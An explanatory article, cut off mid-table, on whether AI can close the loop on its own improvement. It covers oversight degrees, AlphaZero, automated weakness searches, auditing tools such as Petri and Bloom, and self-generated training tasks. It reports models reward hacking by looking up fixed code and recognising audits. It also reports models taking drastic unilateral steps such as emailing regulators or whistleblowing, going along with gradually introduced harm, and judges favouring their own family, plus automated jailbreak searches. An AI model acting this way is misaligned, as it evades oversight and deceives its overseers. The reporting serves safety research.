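# Can AI close the loop on its own improvement? Finding weaknesses, building harder tests and training successors

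## What a fully closed loop would be

In recursive self-improvement, each AI system helps build a successor that is better at building the next one. The idea dates from the 1960s and was mostly theoretical for decades. It has become a practical matter because companies that develop large AI models now use the models for part of the development work, including writing code, running experiments and producing training material. People still direct that work and approve its results. In a closed loop, an AI system would generate, check and apply improvements without human direction or review.

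Suppose a model that writes software keeps failing to fix one kind of bug, such as when two parts of a program write to the same file at once and one overwrites the other's work. An engineer notices the pattern in its failed attempts. Her colleagues write a few hundred practice problems of that kind, each a broken program with tests that a proper repair should pass. They check that every problem has a solution and that no shortcut passes the tests. Then they train the model on these problems. The new version can repair such bugs, and the process starts again with another weakness. The cycle has five steps, which are finding a weakness, building problems, checking them, training the model and repeating the process. In principle, the model could do all five itself.

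### What training does to a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers start with pretraining, in which they run an enormous amount of text through the model and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. This gives the model broad knowledge without training it for any particular task.

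The model practices through reinforcement learning, a process described by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. The model gets a problem and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or searching documents. It makes an attempt, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make whatever led to a high score more likely. Some widely used algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. Here, a task means the problem, the setting for the attempt and the grader together. In the bug example, the setting is a copy of the program with tools to edit and run it, and the grader runs the tests.

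Some graders are more trustworthy than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), uses "verifier" only for a grader whose acceptance guarantees something, such as a program that checks formal proofs, and "judge" for a model that scores attempts without such a guarantee. The tests in the bug example are more reliable than a judge because they run the code, but a wrong repair can still pass them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described how a model can cheat by looking up later versions of the code, where the bug has already been fixed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score for something other than what the score was meant to measure.

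All this improves a model that already exists. A successor is the next model in a line, trained at least partly through the work of the current one. If the old bug-fixer wrote the practice problems, the retrained version is a successor, but only in a minimal sense. Building a new generation of models takes much more work. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides that work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). A loop that kept producing better bug-fixers from one pretrained model would not include most of this work.

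### Who does each step now

The steps of the bug cycle also occur at the scale of a whole company. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers develop ideas, create tests, build systems to run experiments, identify bugs and safety problems, and incorporate the changes that worked into training. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many actions in a row, now do parts of nearly all this work.

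OpenAI's agents run evaluations and troubleshoot to find weaknesses. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs doing, and high-level planning makes up only a small part of the agents' work.

Barber and Denain found that specialised startups, data suppliers with pools of contractors, and in-house teams at the developers all write tasks, mostly for $200 to $2,000 each, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. Checking the tasks is the part that is hard to scale. One founder said that it takes many rounds of revision to make a grader robust against reward hacking, and if no model ever solves a task, a second person may have to solve it blind to show that it can be done. One researcher worried about how to make sure that contractors were not just using language models, so the build step may be somewhat more automated than the buyers of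 tasks intend. Barber and Denain expected the situation to be quite different within a year.

OpenAI published figures on 18 November 2026 showing how often its agents completed assignments without help. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that runs a finished model. The percentages exclude work that researchers kept for themselves, which included most of the ideas. The researchers in charge of pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant, while the researchers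 who handle later training and safety monitoring still credited people alone.

People also still decide whether to repeat the loop. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems." Anthropic told investors in a filing of 2 November that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous development of future frontier models without substantial human oversight, according to a Romanian news report, *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* (2026). So people make most of the decisions that lead from one step to the next, even though agents do much of the work within each step.

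### Degrees of closure

Anthropic's essay describes the route in five stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote all the code and documents themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. In the stage labeled "today", agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated "20XX?" and named "Closing the loop", agents build and train models themselves, and Claude continuously improves future versions of Claude.

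These stages track how much of the work agents do. Chen, Wang and Qu classify loops by a different quantity, namely who validates the improvement, and they distinguish three degrees:

- **Human in the loop.** A person reviews each change. In the bug example, an engineer reads every repair that the model proposes before anyone uses it.
- **Human on the loop.** An automatic signal, such as a test suite or a proof checker, decides what counts as an improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. The model trains overnight on tasks that a program scores, and in the morning the engineer looks at the results and decides whether to release the new version.
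- **Closed.** The system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nobody looks in the morning.

A company's position on one scale does not determine its position on the other. Its agents could write all its code and launch all its training runs, and the company would still be at the middle degree as long as a person who can reject the results reviews them. The classification does not record how well that person understands what she approves.

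Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. The bug-fixer gets better at passing a fixed set of tests, so an outsider can measure its progress, which levels off as it comes to pass nearly all of them. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed external evaluator. A coding model would be doing this if it set its own definition of good code, trained toward it, and then revised the definition in light of what it had become. Nothing guarantees that such a process will converge, or that later versions will be better by any standard the model's makers would accept.

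Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded refinement with a human on the loop. Of these 1,250, 393 are about improving the system's behaviour in use (revising its own answers, or rewriting the prompts and tools around it), 340 about improving its weights through training, 318 about improving the evaluator and 139 about improving the research process. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Closed loops are scarce in every group, and scarcest where the system does research. Chen and colleagues consider closed loops that work on their own evaluator the most consequential, because bounded refinement gradually becomes open-ended there.

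Some of this research has moved away from a closed loop. Early systems had a model criticise and revise its own answers without outside help. In experiments, models largely could not correct their own reasoning this way and sometimes made it worse. Almost every newer system in the survey bases the criticism on an external signal, such as the result of running the code. Chen and colleagues call this a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

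The survey covers only a sample of papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, and only one person corrected the automatic sorting. Chen and colleagues also point out that outsiders know what the leading companies do internally only from what those companies publish. A scarcity of closed loops in papers is therefore good evidence about academic research but much weaker evidence about the companies with the most computing power.

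### Good's argument

The reason for caring whether the loop closes goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would be left far behind (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

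Good's forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on the date. The argument has two weaknesses. First, a machine that can design a better one may make it only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder. If difficulty rises faster than ability, progress slows down instead of exploding. Second, Good defines his machine as surpassing people at everything, including judging whether a new design is any good, so he does not have to explain who checks the work. Present systems surpass people at only some activities, so for them that question is open, and a loop could complete four steps and fail at the fifth.

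### A loop that did close

A closed loop has existed within narrow limits since 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It started from random play and was given only the rules of each game.

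AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. A search procedure uses the network to play out many continuations and comes back with better-informed move probabilities, **π**. The program chooses moves for both sides from **π** until the game is over. The rules then supply the result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce the quantity

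$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises wrong forecasts of the game's result, the term with **π** and **p** pulls the network's initial move probabilities toward those the search found by looking further ahead, and the remaining term keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games.

Training ran for 700,000 such updates, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time, after four hours. It overtook Elmo, the equivalent program in shogi, after less than two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

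Every step of the cycle ran without people. The program's own play exposed its weaknesses, since it lost games when its opponent had learned to exploit a bad habit. Nobody had to build tasks, because the current network was always available as an opponent of exactly matching strength, and the difficulty rose as the network improved. Nobody had to check the tasks either, because the rules define winning, so the program could not win by the rules without really winning. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, still had an automatic gate: a new version had to beat the best previous one by a margin of 55% before it could generate training games. Silver and colleagues removed that gate and let the latest network generate the games whether or not it had beaten the best previous version.

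AlphaZero was also bounded in Chen and colleagues' sense, because its standard never changed. People chose the network's architecture, the search procedure and the formula above, and these stayed fixed throughout training. A loop can therefore be closed without being able to rewrite its own standard, as AlphaZero's was.

Software repair lacks both advantages that games provided. It has no fixed rules that define when a program is correct, only tests that someone wrote, and playing against an equal opponent does not produce an endless supply of realistic bugs. Chen and colleagues argue that every improvement loop rests on the assumption that some signal can substitute for human judgment. They rank the available signals from proof checkers at the top to a model's confidence in itself at the bottom. The assumption holds in chess, but most of the work of building AI systems depends on signals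 well below the top.

### Four tests for a claimed loop

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some count any feedback from AI into model development, while others count only full autonomy. The looser definition includes an established practice, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development refers to work under human supervision, so it does not meet the strict definition. For any such claim, it helps to ask which of the five steps run without people, and to count a step as automated only if nobody has to approve its output.

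The range of tasks a loop works on matters as much. AlphaZero could play three different games with one architecture, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls surprising. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and all three are board games with exact rules. A loop that works on competition mathematics may not work on software, and one that works on software may not help choose a research direction.

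A fully closed loop would also run for many rounds, each building on the last. In November 2026 researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them itself (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems kept from the model while it worked. However, each session began again from the original weights, so the sessions repeated a single round and the gains did not accumulate. Nobody has independently replicated the result, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

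The hardest test is whether each system is better than the last at producing improvements. AlphaZero only partly meets it. A stronger network guided a stronger search, which produced better games for the next version to learn from, but the learning procedure never improved. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (a separate survey from Chen and colleagues', with the same main title), Wen (2026) uses this test as the criterion for the whole subject, so repeated optimisation alone does not count as recursive improvement. Wen finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but no demonstration of self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

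## How AI systems find weaknesses

In the bug example, an engineer read failed repairs until she saw what they had in common. To do the same without her, a system has to write varied inputs, run the model on them, score the outputs, group the failures and decide which groups show a general weakness. Software can already do this when a machine can check the answers, but a person still does a good part of the work when the test is about how a model behaves toward people.

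### From single failures to a pattern

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole sequence for questions with checkable answers. A language model that can search the web and run code writes new questions based on existing benchmark questions, and uses these tools to work out the right answers. The target model then answers each question, and a grader compares its answer with the right one. The question-writing model works in two modes. In the broad mode, it sees a sample of its earlier questions and must move to a different topic. In the narrow mode, it changes a detail of one question, such as a name, to see whether the failure recurs.

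Every question becomes a point in a tree, and new questions grow out of old ones. Since each test costs money, the program needs a rule for where to grow next. Among the points *v* that branch from *u*, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here *p̂*(*v*) is the share of questions generated from *v* that the target got wrong, *N* is the number of times the program has expanded a point, and *β* is a weight set by the user. The first term favours points where the target keeps failing. The second favours points the program has rarely tried, and without it the search could use its whole budget on the first weak spot it found. When the search started from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68% of the generated questions and Grok 4.1 Fast failed 47%. These rates do not measure general ability, because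 the search keeps returning to whatever the model gets wrong.

Two wrong answers about history can have quite different causes, so sorting failures by topic would mislead. Huang and colleagues have a language model describe each error, then group the failures by question and error description together. The grouping method discards isolated failures as noise. For each group, a model then receives a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs show where the weakness stops. For example, if a bug-fixing model fails when two parts of a program write to the same file but succeeds when they write to separate files, its weakness is much narrower than "file handling".

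A group of failures can still be a coincidence. *TRUE* (2026) checks the suspected cause more directly, by inserting it into problems the model had solved and removing it from problems the model had failed. If accuracy barely changes, the suspected cause was probably not the real one. *FailureScope* (2026) compares grouping tasks by which models failed them with grouping them by wording, across 18 models and 1,253 hard tasks. The first method was a better guide to the type of failure.

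### A search paired with a repair

ProbeLLM outputs a description of a weakness. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (Oj, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) adds an agent that acts on such findings. One agent, the "discriminator", searches for data on which a method fails, and another, the "generator", redesigns the method to handle that data. The discriminator then searches for data on which the redesigned method fails.

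The methods are shortcuts for running AI models cheaply. A model that reads a long text stores a record of every piece it has read, called the KV cache, which grows with the text. One kind of shortcut compresses this record, and another, sparse attention, reads only part of it at each step. A third skips some of the computation in generating video, and a fourth stretches a model to texts longer than it was trained for. Each approximates a computation that the model can also do in full, at least on shorter texts, so the full computation provides a standard. An example *b* counts as a weakness of a shortcut *A* only if

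$$S(\text{full}, b) > \tau_0 \quad \text{and} \quad S(\text{full}, b) - S(A, b) > \tau$$

where *S* is the expected score and the two thresholds are set in advance. The full model has to do well on the example and the shortcut has to do clearly worse. The first condition throws out broken or impossible examples, which would otherwise look like failures. For long texts, the searching agent writes a program that makes up the answer first and then buries it in filler, so the answer is certain to be there.

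The search found failures in all four kinds of shortcut:

- **Compression.** The agent put an up-to-date ledger in the middle of a text and an outdated one, marked as stale, at the end, then asked about the up-to-date one. Accuracy fell from 0.93 with the full record to 0.35 with a method called FastKVZip.
- **Sparse attention.** PQCache, set to read 2% of the record, missed items in the middle of a long text. At 5% or more, this pattern no longer defeated it.
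- **Longer texts.** Dual Chunk Attention (DCA) divides a text into chunks, and it failed when the relevant item lay on the boundary between two.
- **Video.** A prompt full of intricate light and mirrored surfaces made the output of a method called SVG drift far from the full model's.

Oj and colleagues ran the complete loop on two of the problems, for two rounds each. For compression, they used another method, Compactor. In the first round, the searching agent hid one ledger entry among many similar ones, and Compactor, which ranks all entries together, discarded it. The designing agent then gave each stretch of text its own share of the storage. In the second round, the searching agent built a chain of clues linked by route numbers, which the new version dropped, and the designing agent changed the scoring to keep distinctive entries. For longer texts, the designing agent first borrowed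 ideas from a published method, then changed how the model numbers positions in the text.

| Test | Original method | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression: first adversarial set | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Compression: second adversarial set | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Compression: RULER, average of six tests | 0.7500 | 0.7682 | 0.7577 |
| Longer texts: first adversarial set | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
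| Longer texts: second adversarial set | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Longer texts: ScienceFiction | 68 | 70 | 74 |
| Longer texts: Coursera | 58 | 60 | 58 |
| Longer texts: PG19 prediction error (lower is better) | 12.45 | 12.19 | 12.12 |

Averaged over the two adversarial sets, scores rose from 0.35 to 0.97 for compression and from 0.20 to 0.90 for longer texts. These large gains are unsurprising because the designing agent was working to raise those scores. The established benchmarks are better evidence, and they show small gains. On RULER, a standard test of long-text ability, two rounds gained 0.77 points, which closed about 6% of the gap to the uncompressed model's score of 0.8806. The second round lost more than half of the first round's gain. Scores on ScienceFiction, a set of questions about long stories, improved by six points. These benchmarks were also not fully held out, since the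 designing agent could run a set of regression tests on any version that looked promising.

Oj and colleagues also argue that the loop must end at the best possible method, if one exists, because the number of inputs up to a given length is finite and every round adds a new one. The proof assumes that the designing agent succeeds every time, and there are so many possible inputs that no real run would come near the end. The two rounds do show that a machine can find a weakness and then make a repair that brings some benefit elsewhere. The underlying models, with four and eight billion weights, stayed the same, so the loop improved the software that runs a model but didn't produce a successor.

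Searches with GPT Luna, a light model, broke FastKVZip for 20 cents on average and DCA for less than one cent. Light models were much better at this than large ones such as GPT Sol and Gemini Pro, which often struggled when given the same instructions.

### Auditing tools

Rainbow Teaming is an early automated method for finding weaknesses in language models. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes it as an evolutionary search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The program keeps a grid in which each cell stands for a combination of features, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. It takes a prompt from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell, and tries it on the target model. A judge compares the result with that of the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the more effective prompt. One run can produce hundreds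 of varied attacks, and according to Samvelyan the method helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. However, people choose the features, and the search cannot add new categories, which *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), the original paper, lists as a limitation.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that tests AI models in situations a person describes in ordinary language. In one of these "seed instructions", an auditor model plays a hospital administrator whose files contain a memo about shutting down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. The auditor invents the files and the software, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceived the user. Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Its researchers also used the tool to recreate an earlier experiment in about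 15 minutes; the original had taken them more than an afternoon.

A finding about whistleblowing shows most clearly what people contributed. Some models, placed inside a fictional company, reported their employer to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts, guessed at four factors that might matter and tested each. Models sometimes blew the whistle even when the supposed offence was dumping clean water into the ocean. The tool generated and scored the conversations, but people found the pattern and thought of the explanation. Anthropic wrote at the time that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one that a person had written. The models it tested are now several generations old, but Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes its researchers still coming up with new scenarios themselves in January 2026.

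Petri is for exploring, and its companion Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and models then analyse the description, invent scenarios, play them out and judge the results. To check the judging, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the transcripts much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. The agreement is good, but the sample is small, and the figures are probably somewhat high because the researchers had refined the judging instructions using these two models' mistakes. In another test, they used hidden instructions to create ten altered models, each with an odd habit, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary models.

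These tools are now used routinely. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI developer. Agents are also taking over some of the work of reading the conversations. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours, an investigating agent gets summaries of the 50 strangest and most worrying of roughly 318 Petri conversations per model, and can open any of them in full.

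### Standards, and what a search can score

A weakness exists only relative to a standard, and a person chose the standard in all of these systems. A search for departures from a reference model will miss that model's own flaws. The loop for shortcuts cannot reveal anything that the full model gets wrong, because the full model defines success. Bloom missed one of the ten planted habits, self-promotion, for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much, so there was no difference to detect.

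The standard for behaviour is also open to dispute. Anthropic describes "misaligned behavior" as a catch-all on which reasonable people will disagree. A developer can at least write down the definition and have people label a sample of transcripts against it, as Gupta and colleagues did. This reveals disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

A search can only find the kinds of failure it can score. ProbeLLM is restricted to questions with verifiable answers. Bloom is suited to finding flattery or bias, but not to judging whether a long proof is right or a program works. Running both finds more kinds of failure, though both would miss code that passes its tests but is very hard to maintain, and a grader can also be faulty.

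Records of real use are the best way to find failures that nobody had written a test for, because a complaint or an accident can reveal them. Anthropic names real incidents among the best sources of new scenarios, and Gupta and colleagues built their test for models that encourage delusions around two examples from real use. In both cases, people chose the incidents.

### Shared blind spots

A model that examines itself or a closely related model may not think of the cases that the target mishandles, or may not see what is wrong with the target's answers. Anthropic found what it calls slight evidence of the second problem when it used five models to judge the same Petri transcripts. GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed with them more closely about other companies' models.

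Using examiners from different companies helps with a model's favouritism toward its own family, and the later version of Petri was tested with auditors from two companies and judges from three. It may help less with weaknesses that examiners don't recognise, because the failures in *FailureScope* follow patterns shared across models, so an examiner from another company may miss them too. Evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion is safer. In the hidden-ledger tests, the right answer is known by design, and even a lightweight model was a good examiner. An auditor that has to simulate a hospital's computer system has no such answer to check against, and its own ability limits what it can find.

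### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. A model can also be suspicious without mentioning it, so Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the target model one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the audit 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because comparing two transcripts on request is easier than becoming suspicious unprompted.

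One remedy is to have a copy of the target criticise the auditor's drafts. Before each move, the auditor writes four versions and revises each in response to the criticism, and the most lifelike version goes into the conversation. With this method, the audit's share of wins rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 7% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Another remedy, for programming tasks, is to run the target inside the real software that programmers use with it. This raised the audit's share of wins from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two remedies worked better than either alone, but the strongest models could still pick out the great majority of audits when asked.

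Greater realism also changed which weaknesses the audits found. In the ordinary audits the harmful purpose was plain, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the more realistic ones the auditor worked the harm gradually into routine tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the more realistic audits, because they no longer provoked the drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that had made up much of its worrying behaviour. An artificial test can therefore miss real weaknesses and also report some that would rarely matter.

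Making tests more realistic can make them less effective at exposing bad behaviour. When Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter for implausible moves, signs of test recognition in Claude models fell by a median of 47.3%, but some models then missed the opportunity to misbehave. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that much longer audits using similar computing power produced more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. Developers can avoid test recognition altogether by studying records of real use, but they then find failures only after those failures have reached users. Test recognition is hardly a problem for the shortcuts in the loop that Oj and colleagues ran, since a compression routine cannot change its behaviour in response to being watched.

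### How much runs without people

The search for shortcuts that break down is the closest to running without people. They choose the problem, write the instructions and the scoring program, and set a budget. After that, the designing agent can start working on a failure without anyone's approval. The search for wrong answers to checkable questions is nearly as automatic, from the first question to a labelled group of failures. The same approach should work for much of programming, where tests can do the scoring. Models also do most of the work in auditing behaviour, but people still supply the ideas, check the judges and decide which findings to believe.

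None of these systems chose what should count as a failure. AlphaZero did not need to, but a system meant to improve in general would, because once it had fixed the weaknesses that its standard for failure could detect, it would have to notice that the standard was incomplete.

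## How AI builds tasks hard enough to teach

Once a system has found a weakness, it needs practice tasks that will correct it. The questions that exposed the weakness may be too hard for this, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always solves. The useful tasks are those it solves only some of the time. Any fixed set of tasks stops being useful once the model has mastered it, so a closed-loop system would have to keep writing new ones at the right level.

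### Why the success rate matters

Suppose the bug-fixing model makes eight attempts at one repair, and each attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. GRPO, a common training algorithm, makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so GRPO makes none of the attempts more or less likely.

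If the model succeeds with probability *p*, its average score is *p*. The variance, which measures how much the scores differ, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01. The chance that all eight attempts get the same score is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

When a model attempts a task in groups of eight and succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The share of groups it learns nothing from falls to about 17% at a success rate of 20%, and to under 1% at 50%. At 99% the share is back to about 92%, because all eight attempts usually succeed.

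This arithmetic shows how to avoid wasting attempts, but not which tasks teach the most. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses earlier theoretical work to argue for a 50% success rate. In that theory, the distance between the current model and the best one that training could reach is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/2*β*², where *β* is a setting of the training algorithm. This minimum is highest at 50%, but a harder task could have more to teach than its minimum. Researchers have chosen different targets.

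### A proposer and a solver

In most of these systems, a model plays two roles. As the proposer it writes tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. One round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. A program discards the ones that are broken.
3. The solver makes several attempts at each remaining task, and a grader scores them.
4. The solver's reward is its score. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
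5. Training adjusts the weights for both roles, and the next round begins.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a single model to both propose and solve tasks, and gave it no human-written problems. Every task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third. If the input is missing, any input that produces the output is correct. If the program is missing, the solver gets several input-output pairs and a short description. Running the program supplies the answer, so the proposer does not need to know it. Python also checks that each program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice. The process started from one program that returns its input unchanged.

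If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula rewards hard tasks most, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875, while four earn only 0.5. Extremely hard tasks earn less on average, though, because the solver often fails all eight attempts and the reward is then zero. The expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, where *p* is the solver's chance of success on each attempt, and it peaks when *p* is about 26%.

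A seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks after practising on tasks it made itself. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with three billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. However, all of them started as base models, which have had little or no training to follow instructions. The general seven-billion-weight version reached 46.8 with self-made tasks, about the same as the 46.7 scored by the release that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

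Python can supply the answers to programming tasks, but a proposer that writes mathematics questions in words has no such help. Huang, Yu and colleagues had the solver answer each question ten times and treated the most common answer as correct. The proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where *p̂* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them match and falls to zero when all of them do. This is a target of 50% agreement, which is the same as 50% success only if the majority is right.

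The proposer and solver were separate copies of one model. In each round, the proposer trained first and then wrote 8,000 questions, of which the solver practised on those where three to seven of its ten answers agreed. The project page for *R-Zero* gives these average mathematics scores for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | Before training | Questions from an untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
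|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| 8 billion weights | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The questions got harder over the rounds. The round-one solver's answers matched the answer key, produced by GPT-4o, on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third's. But the self-made answers also became less accurate. By the same key, 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Gemini's answers as the key and a different sample of questions, the figures were 71%, 56% and 49%. Part of the decline may come from errors by GPT-4o and Gemini, since they probably also make more mistakes on harder questions.

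Using one model for both roles made this worse. The model's answers were right 63% of the time in the first round and 33% in the third, and its mathematics score fell after the first round. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Absolute Zero also used one model, but it used Python to determine which answers were correct.

A model's self-made answers don't always get worse over time. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model labelled easy problems first and then gradually harder ones, and its labels improved over three rounds. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), when the model built answers to command-line tasks from smaller parts, 91% were correct in the first round and 81% in the third, while almost all the answers it gave directly were wrong.

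### Starting from the solution

A model that writes a question first may be unable to tell whether the question has a correct answer. *BenchEvolver* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University, writes the solution first. It takes an existing programming problem with a working solution and changes the solution until the old method no longer works. It then writes the problem that the new solution solves, and runs the solution to get the expected outputs for the tests.

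Suppose the original problem asks for the sum of part of a list. The system might change the solution to handle a list whose values change between questions. If the list is long enough, adding up the numbers each time becomes too slow, and the solver needs a different way to store them. The added difficulty comes from the computation, so the new problem's wording can stay simple.

Several models then attempt the new problem, and the system accepts it only if they succeed less often than on the original. The system chooses the next change using a record of earlier attempts, including the reasons for rejections and the models' errors. An accepted problem can become the starting point for a harder one.

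The researchers tested the solution-first method on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems that leading models could already solve almost completely. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one accepted new problem from 45 of 65 originals when it wrote the solution first, but from only 29 when it wrote the problem statement first. A reviewing model judged 98% of the accepted solution-first problems valid, compared with 79% of the statement-first ones. The method also worked on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, though the results depended heavily on which model wrote the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced accepted tasks from 26 of 27 originals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from only eight.

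Leading models found the new problems much harder. The table gives success rates on 43 hard originals and the 55 problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro derived from them:

| Model | Originals | New problems | Helped select the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | Yes |
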